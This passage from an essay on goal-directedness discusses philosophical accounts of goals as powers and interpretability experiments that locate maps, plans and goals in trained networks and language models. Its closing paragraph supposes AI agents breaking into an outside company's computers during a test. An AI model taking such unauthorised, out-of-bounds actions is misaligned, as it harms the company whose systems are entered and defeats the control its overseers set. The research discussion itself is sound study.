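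In most organisms such conflicts are limited, partly because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them. Describing an organism as having a goal therefore picks out a real pattern that a list of separate functions would miss, even when the organism wants nothing. This is a good defence of the practice, but it doesn't support the no-mystery argument's comparison between carts and animals, because the bee's supposed goal is a fact about why its traits evolved, while the cart's goal is a state that controls what it does next.

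### Goals as powers

Tugby thinks goals are more than useful descriptions. He rejects counterfactual definitions of goal-directedness and proposes that it is a power, a real property directed at some result whether or not that result ever occurs. Fragility is directed at breaking in this sense. On his view, a glass's fragility is more than the fact that it would break if somebody dropped it, because the fragility explains that fact. In the same way, the cart's power to get to G explains why it would go through C if B–G were shut. Unlike fragility, this power belongs to a complex system and is plastic and persistent.

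Philosophers who believe in powers disagree about what makes them directed, and Tugby describes three accounts. On the first, a power is directed at its result much as a thought is directed at its object, so even glass would have a kind of physical intentionality. On the second, directedness is a relation between the power and a type of result, which can hold even if no result of that type occurs. On the third, being directed at an end is a basic feature that has no further explanation.

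All three allow for goals that a system never reaches. But the engineer can already explain why the cart would go through C if B–G were shut, by working through the program with the letter G and the altered map. Replacing the letter would also replace the power. Tugby allows that such a power may be grounded in the powers of a system's parts, meaning that it exists because of them, but denies that it therefore reduces to them. If the power is grounded in this way, it gives the engineer no reason to expect the cart's parts to behave differently, even if it is irreducible.

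The irreducible directedness may also not be what distinguishes goal-directed behaviour. Kodaj objects that an electron has the power to repel other electrons but does not strive to repel them. Tugby can answer that the electron's power is not plastic and persistent enough to count as goal-directed. But the engineer can explain plasticity and persistence by the cart's map, goal and sensors. If Tugby is right, she cannot explain the directedness of the basic powers, but the cart shares that directedness with electrons and wine glasses. Any mystery about powers in general is therefore not a mystery about why Romeo climbs the wall while iron filings do not go round a card.

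### Robust teleology as a possibility

Kodaj wants to define "spooky teleology", his name for what modern science is supposed to have abolished. Like Tugby, he rejects backward causation because a goal may never be reached.

Kodaj also considers a proposal by John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan, who imagined a rock that seeks the centre of the Earth. At every moment it takes the path that will, at least for a short time, bring it closer faster than any other available path. Kodaj replies with a "Moon Stone" that leaps almost all the remaining distance to the Moon every five seconds and falls towards the Earth in between. While falling, it meets the condition for seeking the centre of the Earth, but its goal, if it has one, is the Moon.

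On Kodaj's own definition, a system has spooky teleology with respect to a goal G if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach G that cannot be reduced to the properties of its parts or of anything outside it. In the most extreme case, the disposition could not be reduced even to the system's other properties. Then nothing would unite the many things the system would do in different circumstances except that they all lead to G, and Kodaj thinks the goal would in that sense explain them.

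This is a coherent account of what a physicalist denies, and it shows that robust teleology does not require causes in the future or acorns to have minds. The cart meets the first half of the definition because the seven trips it can make to G have a common end. It fails the second half because those trips also have a common cause, the letter in its memory. A goal can therefore unite many routes without being irreducible.

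Kodaj suggests that robust teleology may be more defensible than it seems, because there are many arguments that organisms, minds or societies have properties their parts cannot account for. But the best-known such arguments about minds concern what experiences feel like, and give no particular reason to think that a rat's ability to find food is irreducible. To support robust teleology, one would need to find an animal that gets round the barrier when complete knowledge of its parts would lead us to predict that it stays put.

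## Finding maps and goals in trained neural networks

An engineer can find out where the cart is going by reading the letter in its memory, because a programmer decided where to store it. Nobody makes that decision for a trained neural network. The network is a long calculation with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program gradually changes the weights until the network's output is good enough, and nobody has to know how the finished network produces that output. For each input, the network also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. If the network has a map or a stored goal, researchers will have to find it among these numbers by experiment. On Searle's view, the cart's map has a meaning only because people gave it one. A critic could not dismiss a map or goal found in a trained network as easily.

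### Reward, outcome and internal state

In reinforcement learning, a training program awards points, called reward, when a network's actions have certain results, and adjusts the network's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used this method to train a network to navigate mazes. The network received a picture of the maze and chose one step at a time. Reaching a piece of cheese earned 10 points, and during training the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, put the cheese in other places. The network then sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right-hand corner instead.

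"The network's goal" could therefore mean three different things:

| Meaning of "goal" | In the maze network | How to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward used in training | Reaching the cheese | Read the training program |
| The outcome the behaviour tends towards | The cheese in some mazes, the corner in others | Watch the network in new mazes |
| An internal state that fixes the outcome | Unknown until somebody looks | Change activations and see where the network goes |

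The trained network cannot be steering by the reward, which was given only during training and does not appear in the picture of the maze. On a theory like Millikan's, the training history might still determine what the network's states are for. But during training, a network that went to the cheese and one that went to the top right would have earned similar rewards, so the reward did little to favour one over the other. The same difficulty arose with the frog and the small dark things, though here anyone can move the cheese and run the network again.

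Mini and colleagues tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. Using three distances, such as the one from that square to the cheese, they predicted the outcome correctly 82 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the outcome even after they allowed for walking distance, as if the network were more likely to head for cheese that looked close. Where the network ends up therefore depends on the maze.

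### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Dennett's intentional stance suggests measuring how strongly a system tends towards an outcome by how well that outcome predicts what the system does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

Suppose a system makes one choice from n possible actions, and let U(a) be the value of action a for the goal we want to test. We predict that the system will take action a with probability

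P(a) = e^(β·U(a)) / (the sum of e^(β·U(b)) over all n actions b).

The number β represents how reliably the system chooses better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it nearly always takes the best action. Among all the predictions that give the system the same average success, this one assumes the least about its behaviour otherwise. The score is then

MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(a) − ln(1/n)],

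where the average is over the actions the system really takes. It measures how much better the goal predicts those actions than random guessing does. In a longer task, the scores for successive choices add up, and the value of each action has to allow for later choices.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has e^(2β) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so β = ln 2. The score is

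0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG |
| --- | --- |
| 50 per cent | 0 |
| 80 per cent | 0.19 |
| 100 per cent | 0.69 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese is just as predictable as one that always finds it, which explains the odd-looking last row. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who dislikes this result could give the avoiding mouse a negative score.

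The score measures evidence for a goal, so it depends on how much evidence the task can provide. Ten two-way choices can give a score of up to 6.9, even if the system pursues its goal no more firmly than the mouse does. In a simulated world with a cliff, the score of the best possible behaviour fell when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four, because more kinds of behaviour would reach the target anyway.

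The score also depends on which goals are considered. If a goal can be about the system's own actions, any system that doesn't act randomly gets the highest score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues ran into the same problem when they found a matching goal and set of beliefs for every system, including a doorstop. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by considering only goals about things other than the actions, but someone still has to choose those things.

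A system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect, which is a more serious limit. When the cart sets off for the demolished room, nothing it does can bring it to G, so its MEG for reaching G is zero, even though the letter G controls every turn it takes. The measure is more exact than Braithwaite's definition but has the same problem with goals that do not exist.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a similar point about a mouse in a maze without cheese. They add that a mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, either now or later. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score shows only how well some formal model fits the system.

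This claim seems too strong. A researcher can feed the mouse something else first, or swap one piece of cheese for another, and many of the possible goals will then lead to different behaviour. Adams and Dickinson separated two explanations of lever-pressing in much the same way. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a finite number of tests will always leave some possibilities open, and that the calculations quickly become unmanageable when several agents respond to one another. But they also say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

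### How hard language models try

A system can also miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort in language models, which are networks trained to continue text. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

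(actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the model's abilities − random result).

In one of their tasks, a model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest possible tower. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but a single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce this error to about 0.2 cm. With four blocks to choose from, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 15.9 cm. It has gained 0.9 cm over random choice when it could have gained 1.8 cm, so its score is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5.

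Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model could measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers from a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the blocks it judged tallest. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

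Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, though even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. In another task, models had to plan two towers of similar height and build them despite random slips and distractions. Two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect when building was the only task, but did no better than the others at the whole task, so they scored lower on how fully they used their abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just the blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the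 level its abilities allowed.

These models are no longer new, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block 16 times. A model with a low score may therefore be dividing its effort between two goals. Similarly, a hungry animal that stops searching to save energy is no less goal-directed. The measure covers only the goal in the instructions, and it does not show how a model stores that goal or any other.

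### Editing the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked for an answer inside the maze network. About halfway through the calculation, its 32,768 activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16, and each position in a grid corresponds to a position in the maze. In eleven of the grids, the researchers saw high activations wherever the cheese was.

They first replaced the activations in these eleven grids with those from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the point where the paths diverge in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. So the grids affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

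Mini and colleagues then raised a single activation in one grid to 5.5, as if there were cheese at the corresponding place. The network often went there and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to send it to places far from its usual path towards the top right. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct path to the chosen square. With the cheese removed from 13 × 13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.647 per step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3 per cent, but the network might still arrive after a detour, so these figures don't measure how often it reached the square. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

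Mini and colleagues describe the eleven grids as representations of the network's goal. Editing them changes where the network goes, as the test for a stored goal requires. But an engineer can redirect the cart either by changing the letter G to D or by changing where the map puts room G. Editing the grids is more like changing the map, because it makes the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else. To show that the network stores cheese as its goal, researchers would have to find a state they could change to make it pursue something else, such as a key, while it still registered where the cheese was.

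Another of their experiments came closer to this. They subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made it much less likely to go to the cheese. The effect was often the same as hiding the cheese from the network, so the subtraction may not have weakened a goal of reaching it. Adding the vector did not make the network more likely to go to the cheese.

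The grids meet the definition of a map in a modest way, since positions in them match positions in the maze and the network uses the match to choose its moves. But they map only the cheese, so the network must get information about the walls from elsewhere. Whatever makes it approach cheese and not avoid it may be spread through the weights with no separate record, much as a bacterium has no record of where the food is. The mazes also have no loops, so there is only one path to any square, and nobody could block that path to test whether the network would take a longer route to the edited target.

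### Changing a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. Their version has four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 board. Planning helps because some pushes cannot be undone and make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement, and its designers did not build in any model for predicting the results of its moves. It repeats its calculation three times before each move.

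Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might keep track of the direction from which the player will next enter each square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. For each, "never" was also a possible value. They looked for this information with linear probes, which score each possible value by multiplying each of the square's 32 activations by a learned number and adding up the results. The probes predicted the player's future moves far better than similar probes that saw only the board.

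The decoded arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes dropped a route that would not work. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of calculation, the decoded plans became more accurate.

This shows only that the activations contain information about what the player will do. To test whether the network uses that information, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 25 with a short and a long route for a box. They rotated and reflected each level to make eight versions of it. The network normally took the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's numbers for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route,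 and the numbers for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted a trial as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random numbers of similar size.

| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player's route, using the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
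| Player's route, using random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, using random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random numbers worked surprisingly often on the player's route, and the results varied widely between the five sets. Merely disturbing the activations along a short route may sometimes be enough to make the network abandon it. But the probes did much better in every layer, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan usually also followed the new route after the change.

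This is stronger evidence than Mini and colleagues had, but it isn't evidence of a stored goal. The boxes still ended up on the targets, and only the route changed, as when an engineer marks B–G closed and the cart goes to G by way of C. The researchers altered a plan. The plan meets the definition of a map, because its parts correspond to squares on the board, connected arrows match connected squares, and the network uses it to choose its moves. It is an unusual map because it shows what will happen, and does so partly because the network will make it happen. Like the bee's dance, it has both directions of fit. If an arrow points left and the player pushes the box right, the prediction was wrong and the plan failed.

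Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a differently built network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether every kind of network can learn to plan in every kind of environment. Their method also finds only what researchers think to look for, and a board of squares makes it easy to guess where a plan might be.

### A language model's map

A language model has no internal grid laid out like a building, so any map it has would be harder to find. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) described grids of up to 15 × 15 squares in text and asked GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square one step at a time. They then trained probes on its activations from just before it started reasoning about its move.

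A linear probe correctly identified only 39 per cent of the squares on 11 × 11 grids, but a slightly more complex probe identified 76 per cent. The decoded maps were blurred and often left out walls, but they placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest grids.

These maps can help explain the model's mistakes. If the cart's map wrongly lists B–G as closed, a turn towards C is a mistake in the building but sensible according to the map. Arghal and colleagues checked the model's moves in the same way and found that, of those that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58 per cent were right on the decoded one. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good. Overall, about 87 per cent of moves were right on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded one, the opposite of what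 one would expect if the model steered by the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost information by choosing only the most likely goal position. Allowing several possible positions raised the decoded grid's figure above the real grid's, but it also gave each move more chances to count as right.

The intervention test was mostly negative. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the player was in a different place. Doing this in one layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in all the layers at once, either where the model read the grid or immediately before it gave its move. But replacing everything the model has computed from the grid is much like showing it another grid. The single-layer edits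 may have failed only because they changed a copy of the map that the model doesn't use, as can happen with the cart's letter. So the model may well use a map, but the interventions have not shown that it uses the one the probes read.

Probe accuracy also changed as the model reasoned, falling from about 75 to 60 per cent for the map and rising from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent for the next move. Perhaps the model needs less of the map once it has chosen a move.

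### A log of beliefs and desires

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) suggests that researchers try a much more ambitious version of such decoding, which he calls "thought logging". A thought logging system would take a description of an AI system's workings and produce a running list of its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is raining or hoping that it will stop. For the cart, the log might include "believes that B–G is closed" and "wants to be at G". A fuller version would also record the system's reasons and the mechanism behind each attitude.

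He acknowledges that the research programme is difficult and that we have nothing like it for people, apart from piecemeal guesses from behaviour and a few known links with brain states. Arghal and colleagues present their work as a contribution to it, and their results show one difficulty. A log based on their probes would list the model's belief about where the goal is, but changing the supposed belief does not change what the model does. An entry about the Sokoban network's plan would be much better supported. The theorems about world models do not remove the difficulty, because they do not show that an agent uses its model.

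Chalmers also allows, rightly, that the logging system may need facts about the environment. The same activations could mean different things in different settings, as the vending machine's state did in the United States and Panama. A thought log would therefore need a theory of content as well as good probes. Its designers would also have to decide whether a system like the numbered cart, which has no separate part for each corridor, should have entries about corridors at all.

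### The goal of a character

Even if researchers found a goal in a language model's activations, someone could deny that it belongs to the model. Everitt and colleagues told each model, "You are an agent inhabiting an interactive environment", and then gave it a task. A network trained to continue text will continue that prompt as such an agent would. Given a story about an agent who wants to knock towers down, the same network would write that agent's part instead. On this view the goal belongs to a character in the text, just as the desire to reach Juliet belongs to Romeo and not to Shakespeare.

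The goal is easy to replace, but that proves little, because an operator can replace the cart's goal just as easily. Steering a cart also differs from writing about Romeo. Shakespeare could have Romeo climb a wall without working out where the footholds were, but if a language model's words control the cart, it will arrive only if those words suit the actual building. A fictional character cannot produce them, so something physical has to connect the goal with the corridors and select the turns, and the network does this as it generates the character's words.

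The argument about characters is partly right, however, because a model's weights do not change when somebody gives it a task. The task is in the text, and it affects the model's moves only through activations the model computes from that text. If somebody deletes the instruction and those activations, the goal is gone. It may therefore be more accurate to say that the goal belongs to the network together with that text. This need not make the goal less real, since the cart could keep its goal on a removable punched card.

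Some tendencies do not come from the instructions. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their grids, and the model picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts. When one of two equally short routes to the goal had a key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. On the character view, the model may have been playing someone who plays computer games and would therefore pick up a key. Nobody had asked it to play that part, so at least the choice of character must come from the network's training.

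This matters when people make claims about what AI agents were trying to do. Suppose a group of agents broke into an outside company's computers during a test, and investigators want to know why. The agents' messages may fit one motive better than another. But the case for that motive would be much stronger if the agents left the company alone in a second test, identical except that breaking in could no longer get them what they supposedly wanted.
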